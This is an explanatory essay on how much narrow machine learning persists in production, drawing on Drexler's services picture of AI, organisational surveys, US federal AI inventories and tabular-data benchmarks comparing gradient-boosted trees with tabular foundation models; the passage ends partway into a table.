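# Narrow machine learning in production systems: how much persists, and what that shows

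## Narrow models and the services picture

A narrow model is a machine-learning model trained to produce one kind of output for one task or domain. The models that screen card payments and recommend videos are narrow, and none of them could write a sentence or summarise a letter. When somebody pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the payment request to the bank that issued the card. Within a fraction of a second, a model estimates the probability of fraud from the amount, the merchant, the hour and the customer's usual habits. A rule compares that estimate with a threshold, and the bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for a code. In a video app, one model selects a few hundred candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, another estimates how likely the user is to watch each candidate, and a third estimates the chance of a click on each ad that could run before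 the video.

Banks and websites ran models like these long before ChatGPT, and many still do. But general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and perform many unrelated tasks on request, have become good at jobs that used to need a separate model, such as translation. This raises the question of whether narrow models will last and, if so, why. The answer also bears on Eric Drexler's argument about advanced AI. Writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed that advanced AI can take the form of many bounded task-performing services instead of one unified agent. We call this the services picture.

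### Some basic terms

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers from examples. A bank's engineers, for instance, feed in past payments, each marked as fraudulent or honest, and a program adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the marks. Inference is running the finished model on a new payment. Training and inference usually happen at different times and often on different machines. Drexler (2019) relies on this separation in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointing out that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software. A fraud model released this way can score a million payments without any change to its parameters.

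A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on a wide body of data and many people then reuse for different purposes. Large language models are the most familiar kind. A domain foundation model is one whose training data all come from one field or are all of one type, such as weather records or ad clicks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples from the job at hand, instead of starting a new model from random numbers.

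An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, a user, a text or an image, so that similar things lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions. A video app can store one embedding per video and one per user, then fetch the videos whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Drexler cites a search method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on a single processor, and notes that the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

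Distillation means training a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student typically has less breadth and perhaps slightly lower accuracy, but it is much cheaper to run.

### Four senses of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow for at least four reasons. It may do only one task, be trained on data from only one domain, or have few parameters. It may also have little freedom to act, so that it returns a number or text but cannot itself send money, edit files or run programs. Five systems show how a system can be narrow in some of these senses but not others.

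| System | Task | Training data | Size | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard | One: the chance that a borrower defaults | Past loans and credit records | Perhaps a few dozen numbers | None: returns a score |
| Ad ranker with a trillion parameters | One: the chance of a click or purchase | One platform's behaviour logs | Enormous | None: returns a score |
| Machine-learned weather model | One operation (the next state of the atmosphere) with many uses | Decades of weather records | Tens of millions of parameters to a billion or so | None: returns a forecast |
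| Language model prompted to read invoices | One in this use, a great many on request | Broad text, often images too | Usually billions of parameters or more | Little: returns a date, a supplier and an amount |
| Coding agent | Many, mostly in software | Broad, with a lot of code | Usually billions of parameters or more | Wide: edits files and runs commands |

The scorecard is narrow in every sense, which may be why people run the senses together. It gives points for facts such as years in a job or missed payments, adds them up, and reads the odds of default off the total. The ad ranker does something similar in spirit at a preposterous scale. Most of its parameters typically sit in lookup tables that hold embeddings for users, ads and pages, and any one prediction touches a tiny part of them. By parameter count it is larger than many language models, and it still can't do anything except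 estimate the chance of a click. (That doesn't make its effects small. The software around it spends advertisers' money and fills people's screens on the strength of those estimates.)

The weather model is hard to classify in the task column because it could count as one task or many. It repeats a single operation, but forecasters use the result for storm tracks, wind power and deciding whether to salt the roads.

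The invoice reader and the coding agent in the last two rows can run on the same language model, with the same parameters. They are separated by a prompt, a loop and a set of permissions. Freedom to act is therefore a property of the whole system, and inspecting the model cannot reveal it. The invoice reader is limited by how somebody configured it, so a company could turn it into a rather different system in an afternoon by giving it access to the payment software. No set of permissions would get a scorecard to write code, because it lacks the ability.

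Drexler also treats most of these things separately. He lists several ways to constrain an AI system, including limiting the information it receives, distilling the model to limit how much information it holds, and training it on a focused curriculum. These correspond roughly to data, size and task. He is clearest about freedom to act in a talk that shares the report's title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018). There he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and if it does some planning and interacts with the world. He granted that the line is blurry, and he counted self-driving cars as agents. His example of a non-agent was a translation system that contains complete knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, and that takes in one string of characters and puts out another.

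### Drexler's claim

Drexler's report was a reply to writers on the risks of superintelligence, who had mostly pictured a single self-improving agent with its own goals. Drexler suggested starting from what AI developers actually make, which is systems that perform tasks for a client, and asking where that leads as the systems get better. He called the endpoint comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of systems that would be generally intelligent as a whole, even though no single system had to be.

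In Drexler's account, each service is bounded, and the generality comes from AI development, which he treats as one more service. Advances in AI will let people automate human tasks piece by piece, and AI research and development consists of human tasks, so people can automate it in the same way. The work includes finding out what a client wants, then designing, testing, deploying, monitoring and upgrading a system. Once software can do all this, it can meet a request for a new ability by building a new system, and the software itself need not change.

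He compares services to tiles on a floor. The floor is the space of all possible tasks, each service covers part of it, and broader services are bigger tiles. Where there is a gap, a slower and more expensive service trains a new one to fill it. In the card payment example, when a new scam appears, a development service gathers examples, trains and tests a detector, and hands it over. The detector can be as simple as a scorecard because the development service does all the sophisticated work.

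Drexler also gives reasons to expect specialisation. Bodies of knowledge such as organic chemistry and financial management depend little on one another, so separate learners can acquire them in parallel, and merging the daily work of the two fields would bring little benefit. Of AI, he wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across all human knowledge. This part of his argument has held up least well, since a single language model now answers questions about both fields. A forum comment, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, argues that the field of AI has not become modular at all.

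It's hard to say exactly how badly Drexler's claim has aged, though, because he also counted division of labour inside a network as specialisation. He describes a Google translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts developed specialities during training without anyone assigning them. By that standard, a single very large and general model can satisfy the claim. He wrote that the architecture of complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which excludes few designs.

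Two further features of the claim limit how far deployment data can support it. Drexler says his model partly describes how people build AI and partly recommends that they keep building it that way, because he thinks it is safer. Evidence about narrow models in banks and video apps bears only on the description. He also thought somebody would probably build powerful general agents unless others actively prevented it, so he was not predicting a world without them. He argued that the practical case for building them was weak.

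### The popular reading

Many people took a cruder idea from the report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years later, describes the general impression as being that developers train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. The post acknowledges that Drexler may not have intended this. It criticizes him for neglecting foundation models, but excuses him because the report came out shortly before GPT-2. It concludes that the core of Drexler's model needs an update but isn't necessarily wrong.

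Drexler's report doesn't support the from-scratch reading. He defines a service by what it does and leaves the implementation open. He writes that a system can be kept to one task without restricting what it knows about the world. He expects developers to reuse tested components for new purposes and to look for existing networks to fine-tune. He also reports a small case of absorption, in which a more general model takes over uses that narrow ones had served. Google researchers trained one translation network on twelve language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Drexler was surprised and plainly pleased by this result.

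Still, the popular reading has some basis in the report. Elsewhere he observes that networks for recognising faces, classifying images and parsing scenes are all distinct, and he says it would be surprising if one architecture were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and processing French. A reader who remembered that passage but forgot the translation chapter would think he meant one model per task.

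The two versions fail under different conditions. If general-purpose models replaced every narrow model, that would refute the from-scratch version but not Drexler's own, because a language model that only reads invoices is still a service. Conversely, banks could keep using small fraud models indefinitely while AI companies built the unified agents he considered unnecessary. The persistence of narrow models is therefore only modest evidence for his view. It supports the claim that specialisation is worthwhile and that buyers want bounded jobs done, but it doesn't show what the most capable systems will look like.

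### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that narrow models will remain in use because of the nature of the jobs they do. A card payment must be approved or declined almost at once, the best evidence about a customer sits in private records, and a lender may have to explain to a regulator how it arrived at a score. Better language models would not remove these constraints. If the hypothesis is right, engineers with full access to the best general models will keep choosing narrow ones for new projects, and will mostly replace retired narrow models with newer narrow ones. General models may become as accurate on some of these tasks and still not be adopted because they cost more or run more slowly.

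The rival hypothesis is that narrow models are a shrinking remnant. A bank keeps its fraud model because it works, it is already paid for, and replacing it might disrupt card payments. On this view, new projects will start from general models, and narrow ones will cluster in old systems. Each generation of general models will close some of the gap in accuracy, and each fall in price will move more uses to them. General models should take over text tasks early, because those most resemble what language models learn from, and tasks that use transaction tables or click logs late.

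Both hypotheses predict that many narrow models are in use now, so counting them can't show which is right. Evidence that could distinguish the hypotheses includes which kind of model firms choose for new systems, how the two kinds perform on the same task with the same data, and whether the gap changes over several years. Each hypothesis could also be right about different tasks. That seems the most likely outcome, with narrow models disappearing from text classification but remaining in fraud scoring. The interesting question would then be which tasks narrow models are still used for and whether that set is changing.

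### Four routes for general models

General models can enter a production system (one in regular use whose outputs affect real decisions) in four ways, only some of which involve removing a narrow model.

The simplest case is direct replacement, which fully counts as absorption. The bank sends the details of a payment to a language model, asks whether the payment looks fraudulent, and switches the old model off.

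Another is adaptation to a domain. Engineers fine-tune a general model on the bank's own payments, or train a domain foundation model on such data and use it for fraud, credit limits and marketing at once. These models are hard to count as either narrow or general. A language model fine-tuned to return only a fraud score was trained broadly but does one narrow task, so one can reasonably call it a narrow model derived from a general one. A domain foundation model that replaces ten separate models reduces the number of models but still works only within its domain.

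General models can also supply labels or embeddings for narrow models. A language model might sort a hundred thousand customer complaints into fraud and everything else, so that engineers can train a small classifier on the result. It might also turn each video's description into an embedding that the app's ranking model uses as an input. A general model can also be distilled into a narrow one, or act as a coding agent that writes the training program for a new fraud model, a role close to Drexler's development service. In each case the general model runs beforehand, and a narrow model still produces the output in production, such as the fraud score when a customer taps a card.

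Last, a general model can call narrow models as tools. For example, when a customer asks the bank's chat assistant why a payment failed, the language model behind the assistant requests the fraud score and uses it to write an explanation. Drexler expected this arrangement, with broad services acting as clients of narrower ones. The fraud model is still used as before, with one more system calling it, but the bank would truthfully answer yes if a survey asked whether it uses generative AI in handling fraud.

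## Surveys and counts of deployed systems

The share of deployed machine learning that is narrow depends heavily on whether one counts organisations, models or outputs. A bank might run thirty narrow models, including a fraud model that scores a million card payments a day, and also pay for a supplier's chat assistant, which 5,000 employees each consult twenty times a day. A survey of organisations would count the bank once under narrow models and once under general ones. A count of models would find thirty narrow ones and one general one, or no general ones if the bank's engineers left out the model the supplier runs. A count of outputs would find at least a million narrow predictions a day and 100,000 answers from the assistant.

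The result reverses when the systems are measured by computation. A fraud model with a thousand small decision trees needs perhaps ten thousand comparisons to score a payment. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If the assistant has 50 billion active parameters and writes 300 tokens, one answer takes about 30 trillion operations. Over a day, the assistant does roughly 300 million times as much arithmetic as the fraud model. The bank is imaginary, and a company that ranks ads for billions of people would look very different, since its narrow models can be enormous. Still, a percentage means very little unless the reader knows what was counted.

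Most published figures count organisations, probably because a respondent can answer for a whole company by ticking a box.

### Company surveys

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 60% of organisations investing in AI had implemented generative AI in late 2024. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code, and it mostly runs on general-purpose models. Fewer organisations had implemented rules-based AI (54%) or pattern-recognition models (51%), which presumably include fraud and forecasting models. The 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior IT and business staff in North America and Europe, according to a shorter summary from S&P Global (2025). The figure for generative AI had been 41% a year earlier.

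That is fast growth, but the bar for inclusion was low. More than half of the 60% had generative AI only in particular departments or projects. A separate S&P survey of 589 people in autumn 2024 found 26% using stand-alone AI tools from their employer, 26% using AI features inside existing software, and 19% using tools their employer had not approved. A firm can therefore count as a user of generative AI just by renewing its office software. To count as a user of pattern recognition, it usually needs a data team or a purchased product that contains a model, and a marketing manager may not know that the firm's payment processor runs one. The survey therefore probably undercounts narrow models. It also treats a firm that scores every transaction the same as a firm with one trial in one warehouse.

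S&P also found that some firms were planning to add an older kind of AI during a boom in a newer one, which suggests that firms don't only move from older kinds to newer ones. About 20% of respondents had fully integrated rules-based AI, and 36% expected to have done so within a year. S&P links this interest to falling confidence in the accuracy of model outputs. However, hand-written rules aren't machine learning, and the firms may not carry out their plans.

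The order was reversed in Domino Data Lab's *Survey reveals AI's real-world priorities* (2024), published that August. Predictive AI, which Domino equates with machine learning, was in production at 53% of companies and generative AI at 49%. The research firm BARC surveyed 278 AI leaders for Domino, which sells software for building and running models and so has some commercial interest in the results. According to insideHPC's *95% of Enterprises Need to Upgrade their Governance for GenAI Workloads* (2024), the respondents were senior directors and above at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

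Both surveys are too old to describe current use, but they show how a survey's design can change the ranking of types of AI. S&P's respondents rated their level of usage of each type, while Domino reported on projects that companies had put into production. A subscription to a chat assistant counts as usage, but few people would call it a project. BARC's respondents ran AI programmes at large firms, so they were more likely to have data scientists and to know what they had built. The labels may also matter. "Predictive AI" describes a demand forecast well, whereas "pattern recognition" might make a business manager think of cameras. Domino's gap may also be due to chance, since even a random sample of 278 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. S&P's sample was large, so its nine-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but a misleading category could still have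 skewed the result.

Domino also reported that 41% of leaders had projects in production that used predictive and generative AI together. If all these percentages share a base, at most 8% of companies had generative AI in production without also having a project that combined the two. With that much overlap, growth in one kind of AI is no reason to infer a decline in the other. Domino Data Lab's publicity has since shifted to returns on investment, as in *AI ROI Fails to Outpace Spend for 57% of Enterprises* (2026), which draws on a survey of 639 senior leaders.

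*Generative and Agentic AI in 2026* (Suer and Lett, 2026) found that 34% of organisations were using generative AI in production at the end of 2025, compared with S&P's 60% a year earlier. Suer and Lett say use more than doubled in 2025, so their figure is probably lower because S&P left out organisations that weren't investing in AI at all. They also separate production from experimentation, which slightly more than half of organisations reported. No kind of AI was in production at more than 50% of organisations, including conventional data science and machine learning. The public summary gives no sample size, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the contrast.

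The most recent large survey is by the consulting firm McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. Chatbots are the most widely scaled tool, at 47%. Specialised AI tools are much less widely scaled, at 44% among the small group McKinsey calls high performers and 24% among everyone else. Specialised tools are not necessarily narrow, since one could be a model that forecasts demand for spare parts or a contract-reading product that sends every page to a large language model.

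Other McKinsey results offer indirect evidence of narrow models. Respondents most often report scaling AI agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but they most often report cost savings from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Forecasting and inspection models seem a more likely source of most of the savings in factories and warehouses than agents do. This evidence is only suggestive, because savings are easier to measure in a factory than in a legal department, and chatbots may account for some of them.

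### What practitioners work on

People who build models can say more about what is in production than a manager who answers for a whole company. Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025) summarises answers from 135 of them, mostly machine-learning engineers, data scientists and people who keep models running. Respondents could choose several kinds of work:

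| Kind of work | Share in 2025 | Change since 2024, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 59% | +12 |
| Time series and forecasting | 58% | +16 |
| Tables of data | 44% | +6 |
| Recommender systems | 36% | +5 |
| Text without large language models | 32% | −6 |
| Images and computer vision | 30% | +6 |

Language models lead by a small margin, and the work that narrow models usually do has also grown. The only decline in the table is in older methods for text, where both hypotheses in the previous section predict that general models will take over first. Demand forecasting was the most common application at 52%, up 20 points, while fraud detection fell four points to 24%.

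The answers about software show the same pattern. Asked for their main machine-learning library, 33% of respondents named scikit-learn, a standard collection of conventional methods that is rarely used to build language models. Another 20% named one of three libraries for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. Together these make up 53%, compared with 35% for PyTorch and related libraries, which engineers use for neural networks of every size. So in 2025 about half of these practitioners still worked mainly with tools for small models trained on a firm's own data.

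The survey is small, and its year-on-year changes look unreliable. The share of respondents using Amazon's cloud fell 22 points in one year, which can't reflect the market as a whole. The share giving their country as the USA fell 14 points, to 4%, so the mix of respondents had evidently changed. That could also explain some of the jump in demand forecasting. Even a perfectly random sample of 135 would have a margin of error of about eight points, and some questions had as few as 64 answers. A six-point change is therefore weak evidence, including the one that fits the hypotheses. The levels probably give a fair picture of one community of practitioners.

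The survey also counts models in production. The typical respondent's organisation had between 10 and 20, and 13% of organisations had between 100 and 1,000. Narrow models explain these numbers more easily, because a retailer may train a separate forecaster for each region or product line, whereas a single language model can serve every department. Model counts are therefore biased towards narrow models, just as company surveys probably favour general ones. A retailer that merged 200 forecasters into one would have 199 fewer models but would still depend on a narrow model for the same forecasts.

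DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a smaller community poll covering 2025–2026, found fewer models, with 45% of respondents reporting two to five. It also found that 48% never retrain their models after deployment, which would fit the idea that many narrow models stay in use because nobody reconsiders them. But the published percentages are consistent with fewer than thirty respondents, so the poll is weak evidence.

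### Government inventories

An inventory is better evidence than a survey because it lists actual systems. US federal agencies must report their AI uses each year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Government Accountability Office used these reports to count generative uses separately at eleven agencies. Total reported uses at those agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative uses rose from 32 to 282.

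Generative uses rose ninefold, but other kinds of AI accounted for more than half of the net growth. Non-generative uses increased by 289, from 539 to 828, while generative uses increased by 250. Three-quarters of the 2024 entries were still not generative. GAO had picked agencies that reported at least one generative use, which if anything should inflate the generative share.

This is the best evidence in these counts that organisations were still adding narrow systems after general models became available. But "not generative" is a looser category than "narrow", and some of the 289 may be old systems that an agency listed for the first time. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes part of the growth in the inventories to clearer reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025. The figures are also two years old, and the generative share has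 probably risen since.

The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings describes the same inventory as covering 41 agencies and growing by 69%. The growth rates differ mainly because Brookings starts from a larger 2024 total, of about 2,130 by its own percentages. Since even an official list's growth rate depends on which edition of the previous year's list is used, a difference of a few points between two surveys is weak evidence of a real difference.

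NASA alone accounts for about 400 of the additional entries. It reported 425 uses, up from fewer than twenty, a rise of roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the government-wide rise probably reflected both better reporting and real growth, as well as NASA's increase.

Many entries in the federal list of AI uses aren't production systems. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were still in pilot or earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, about half the total. Together, these figures suggest that around two in five entries, perhaps 1,400 systems, are in regular use. If generative projects are newer on average, which seems likely, the full list overstates their role in daily operations.

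GAO separated generative uses from others, but coverage of the 2025 list doesn't. It does name text summarisation, pattern recognition, predictive modelling and chatbots among the common uses. Government Executive counts 102 entries that use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude, together less than 4% of the list. The share that uses general-purpose models is at least that large and possibly much larger, since many other products contain a language model.

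An inventory entry can also represent very different amounts of use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to report certain widely used applications once, even when many offices have them. An assistant available throughout a department could therefore be one entry, as could an anomaly detector on a single network. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 215 high-impact uses include a tool that summarises clinical data, a voice bot for call centres and an anomaly detector that can enforce its own findings. Each counts as one use, regardless of how many patients or computers it affects.

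An outsider can't tell what kind of model many of the entries describe. Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries give no details of how the system was developed. Among those that do, contractors built about 63% of the systems, alone or with agency staff. A contractor that sells "anomaly detection" might deliver a small statistical model or a language model that reads log files, and the agency may not know or care which. The list also leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies' national security uses, and including them could shift the balance in either direction.

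### Predictions, computing and money

The table gives the most useful figure for each unit. Only the rows for organisations, practitioners and systems separate general models from anything else.

| Unit | Figure | Source and sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Generative AI 60%, pattern-recognition models 51%, among those investing in AI | S&P Global; 1,006 IT and business staff | October–November 2024 |
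| Organisations | 47% scaling chatbots | Tinkoff and colleagues; 1,719 respondents | May–June 2026 |
| Practitioners | Language models 59%, forecasting 58%, tables 44% | Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning; up to 135 respondents | 2025 |
| Systems | 282 of 1,110 AI uses generative | GAO; 11 US federal agencies | 2024 |
| Models | 10 to 20 in production at the typical organisation | Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning; up to 135 respondents | 2025 |
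| Predictions | No count; 43% say under a tenth of their models run in real time | Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning; up to 135 respondents | 2025 |
| Computing | No figure in these surveys and inventories | – | – |
| Money | 28% spend over a tenth of their technology budget on AI of all kinds | Tinkoff and colleagues; organisations that use AI | May–June 2026 |

Narrow models should do best in the row for predictions, because a payment network or video app makes them constantly, without a user requesting them. Company surveys are a poor way to check this, because a respondent who knows that the firm uses fraud detection is unlikely to know how many scores it produced last month.

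The table's closest measure of usage comes from the Institute's survey, in which 43% of respondents say that fewer than one in ten of their models answer in real time. The rest of those models run in batches, such as a retailer's overnight forecasts of the next day's sales at each shop. A language model that took three seconds over each forecast might still meet that deadline. If narrow models persist in batch work, the need for instant answers can't be the main reason, and cost, accuracy or habit must matter more.

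Suer and Lett report that 72% of organisations had allocated or reallocated some of their technology budget to generative AI by the end of 2025, but this figure doesn't show how much they allocated. Spending would be a biased measure anyway. In the imaginary bank, the assistant comes with a monthly invoice labelled "AI", while the fraud model's costs are mostly engineers' salaries and a small share of some servers. An accountant adding up AI spending would easily find the assistant but might miss the fraud model, even if switching off the fraud model would cost the bank far more than switching off the assistant.

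### Whether general models replace old systems

None of these figures measures absorption directly. If a bank retires a narrow complaints classifier and gives the job to its chat assistant, a company survey will probably record no change, because the bank still has other narrow models and already had the assistant. The survey answers would be the same if the bank kept the classifier and used the assistant alongside it. A rising generative share in an inventory is also ambiguous. At the eleven agencies in GAO's figures, the generative share rose from about 6% to 25% in a year, but the number of other uses also rose, so additions alone could have produced the whole change.

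The federal inventory comes closest to showing how much narrow machine learning persists, because it lists individual systems every year. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, which leaves roughly another thousand from 2024 without a match. Some agencies don't give their entries a permanent identifier, so an unmatched entry could be a system that an agency switched off, renamed, merged with another or replaced with a language model. Asking the agencies what happened to a random hundred of these systems would reveal more about how often language models take over from narrow systems than another survey of a thousand executives.

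## Benchmarks on business tables

One reason to keep a narrow model is that no more general model predicts as well. Researchers can test this by giving both kinds of model the same data. Much of the data that banks, shops and insurers hold is in tables, where each row is a case, such as a loan, and each column is a fact about it. The task is usually to predict one column, such as whether the borrower defaulted, from the others. For decades the standard tool was gradient-boosted trees, which engineers train from scratch on each table. The strongest rival is now the tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that predicts a column of a new table from example rows, without training on that table.

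### How gradient boosting works

Suppose a supplier wants to predict how many days late its customers will pay, and has only three past invoices to learn from.

| Invoice | Amount | Customer | Days late | First guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €300 | Old | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | €300 | New | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | €5,000 | Old | 12 | 6 | 12 | 11.5 |

The program first predicts the average, 6 days, for every invoice, which leaves errors (actual minus predicted) of −4, −2 and +6. It then fits a small decision tree to those errors. This tree has a single yes-or-no question, and the program chooses whether the amount exceeds €1,000 because that split leaves the least squared error. The errors average −3 for the two small invoices and +6 for the large one. Adding these corrections to the first predictions gives 3, 3 and 12 days.

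The remaining errors for A, B and C are −1, +1 and 0. Splitting on the amount can't reduce them because A and B have the same amount, so the second tree splits on whether the customer is new. It adds a day to the prediction for B and subtracts half a day from those for A and C. The prediction for C gets slightly worse, but the total squared error falls from 2 to 0.5.

Each round computes F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x), where F is the prediction so far, h is the new tree and η is a step size. The example uses η = 1, but engineers usually choose about 0.1 or less and add hundreds of trees, because small steps make the model less likely to fit noise in the data. The method's name includes "gradient" because the leftover error y − F is the negative gradient of the loss ½(y − F)² with respect to F. For a yes-or-no outcome such as fraud, the program uses a different loss, and each tree fits y −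 p, where p is the predicted probability.

Trees suit business tables because a tree only compares each value with a threshold, so only the order of the values matters. If a few customers earn a thousand times the median income, the tree is unaffected, and taking the logarithm of every income would leave its grouping of the training rows unchanged. A neural network multiplies values by weights, so engineers normally have to rescale a column like that first. Trees can also combine an age, a postcode and an amount in euros without a common scale, and they cope well with sharp jumps, such as a fee that starts at exactly €1,000.

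### How a tabular foundation model works

Developers train most of these models on artificial tables. Neuralk, a Paris company that sells such models, describes the method in *Seldon TFM family* (2026). A program draws a random graph of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that influence it, and generates numbers from it. It uses some variables as the columns of a table and another as the target. It turns some columns into categories, deletes cells from half of the tables, and discards any table whose target is unpredictable. The network then receives some rows with their target values and others without, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the hidden values.

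The network learns to approximate p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ, where D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its unknown answer, and φ is a process that might have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. Nobody can compute the integral for a realistic range of processes, so the network learns its approximation from many examples. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that two leading models were pretrained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows. Pretraining still takes little compute compared with that of a large language model. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report two to three weeks of training on eight graphics processors.

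The supplier would give the finished model its three old invoices along with a new one. The network turns each row into an embedding, compares the new row with the labelled ones, and returns a prediction in a single pass, without changing its parameters. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that quite different networks of this kind end up relying on simple measures of similarity between rows.

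A tree model doesn't need its training data after training, but a tabular foundation model needs the labelled rows, or stored results computed from them, every time it predicts. A bank using a tabular foundation model would therefore put a shared network and its own records into production.

### TabArena

The best-known comparison on small and medium tables is *TabArena*, a public leaderboard. To create it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, came from images or other non-tabular data, or had no real prediction task. The 51 tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows and come from fields such as finance, marketing and healthcare (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

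The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings, which averages many separate decision trees, has a rating of 1000.

In 2025 the results were close. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost, a tree-based model, ranked first. When Erickson and colleagues combined several tuned versions of each model into an ensemble, conventional neural networks matched or slightly outperformed the tree models. The foundation model TabPFNv2 won by a large margin, but only on the 33 tables small enough for it, which had at most 10,000 training rows.

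By 16 November 2026, tabular foundation models had taken the top places on the leaderboard. *Seldon TFM family* reports the official standings from that date, with 109 entries. LimiX-2-1016 led with about 1998 points, Kumo-Tabular had about 1971, and Neuralk's own Seldon was fourth with 1904, although their confidence intervals overlap. The top twelve entries all ran with default settings, without tuning for each table.

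The fullest published figures are two months older and come from *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN models. In the table below, "improvability" is the average share of a model's error that the user would eliminate by switching to the best model for each dataset.

| Model on TabArena | Elo | Improvability | Training, seconds per 1,000 rows | Prediction, seconds per 1,000 rows |
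|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| RealMLP (conventional network), tuned ensemble | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM (trees), tuned ensemble | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost (trees), tuned | 1382 | 16.3% | 1,346 | 0.04 |
| CatBoost, default | 1355 | 16.9% | 5.88 | 0.02 |

The Elo gap between TabPFN-3.5 and tuned CatBoost implies that the foundation model wins about 94% of comparisons, but Elo doesn't measure the margin of each win. The improvability figures suggest that TabPFN-3.5's errors are very roughly a tenth smaller than CatBoost's. A reduction of that size could be worth a lot of money to a large lender but nothing to a small supplier collecting unpaid invoices.

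The training times also make the foundation model look slightly better than it is. Tuning CatBoost takes over 200 times as long as running it with default settings and gains 27 points, so a busy team might skip the tuning. With default settings, CatBoost trains in a few seconds and predicts about 20 times faster than TabPFN-3.5, even though TabPFN-3.5 ran on a graphics processor.

### Random, temporal and grouped splits

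TabArena includes only tasks for which a random split is appropriate. In a random split, test rows are picked at random from the same pool as the training rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with this restriction through two fraud analysts who have the same transaction data. Alice looks for past fraud for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled rows come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split is a fair test. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. A random split would let his model learn from next week's frauds before being tested on this week's, and its score would be too high.

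A model that has to work on new customers, hospitals or countries needs to be tested with a grouped split, in which no group appears in both the training and test data. On two grouped datasets, Purucker and colleagues found that using random splits instead greatly changed the ranking of the models.

BeyondArena, a benchmark released in June 2026, covers all three kinds of split. It has 142 datasets, chosen by hand from 1,128, with between 100 and a million training rows. It compares 11 models, three of them tabular foundation models. The foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while tuned trees and conventional networks led on grouped data and on larger tables. Foundation models clearly won on half of the datasets, at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another fifth, and conventional models clearly won on the remaining 42.

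Purucker and colleagues did not run two of the three foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. They gave both models the score of a default random forest there, so the overall averages partly reflect the random forest's performance. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did run on the large tables, as did TabPFN-3, which they added later. Both fell far behind, so the substituted scores don't fully explain the foundation models' weakness on large tables.

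Large size also explained much of the apparent weakness on temporal data, since 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, against 8% of the others. Once the analysis allowed for size, only grouping remained as a significant handicap. Bob's task as such may therefore be less of a problem for foundation models than the volume of his data. (Drift in a live fraud system, where criminals react to the model, is harder than anything in a fixed dataset.)

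### TabPFN-3.5 and later models

The limit on table size has risen quickly across the TabPFN family.

| Model | Released | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
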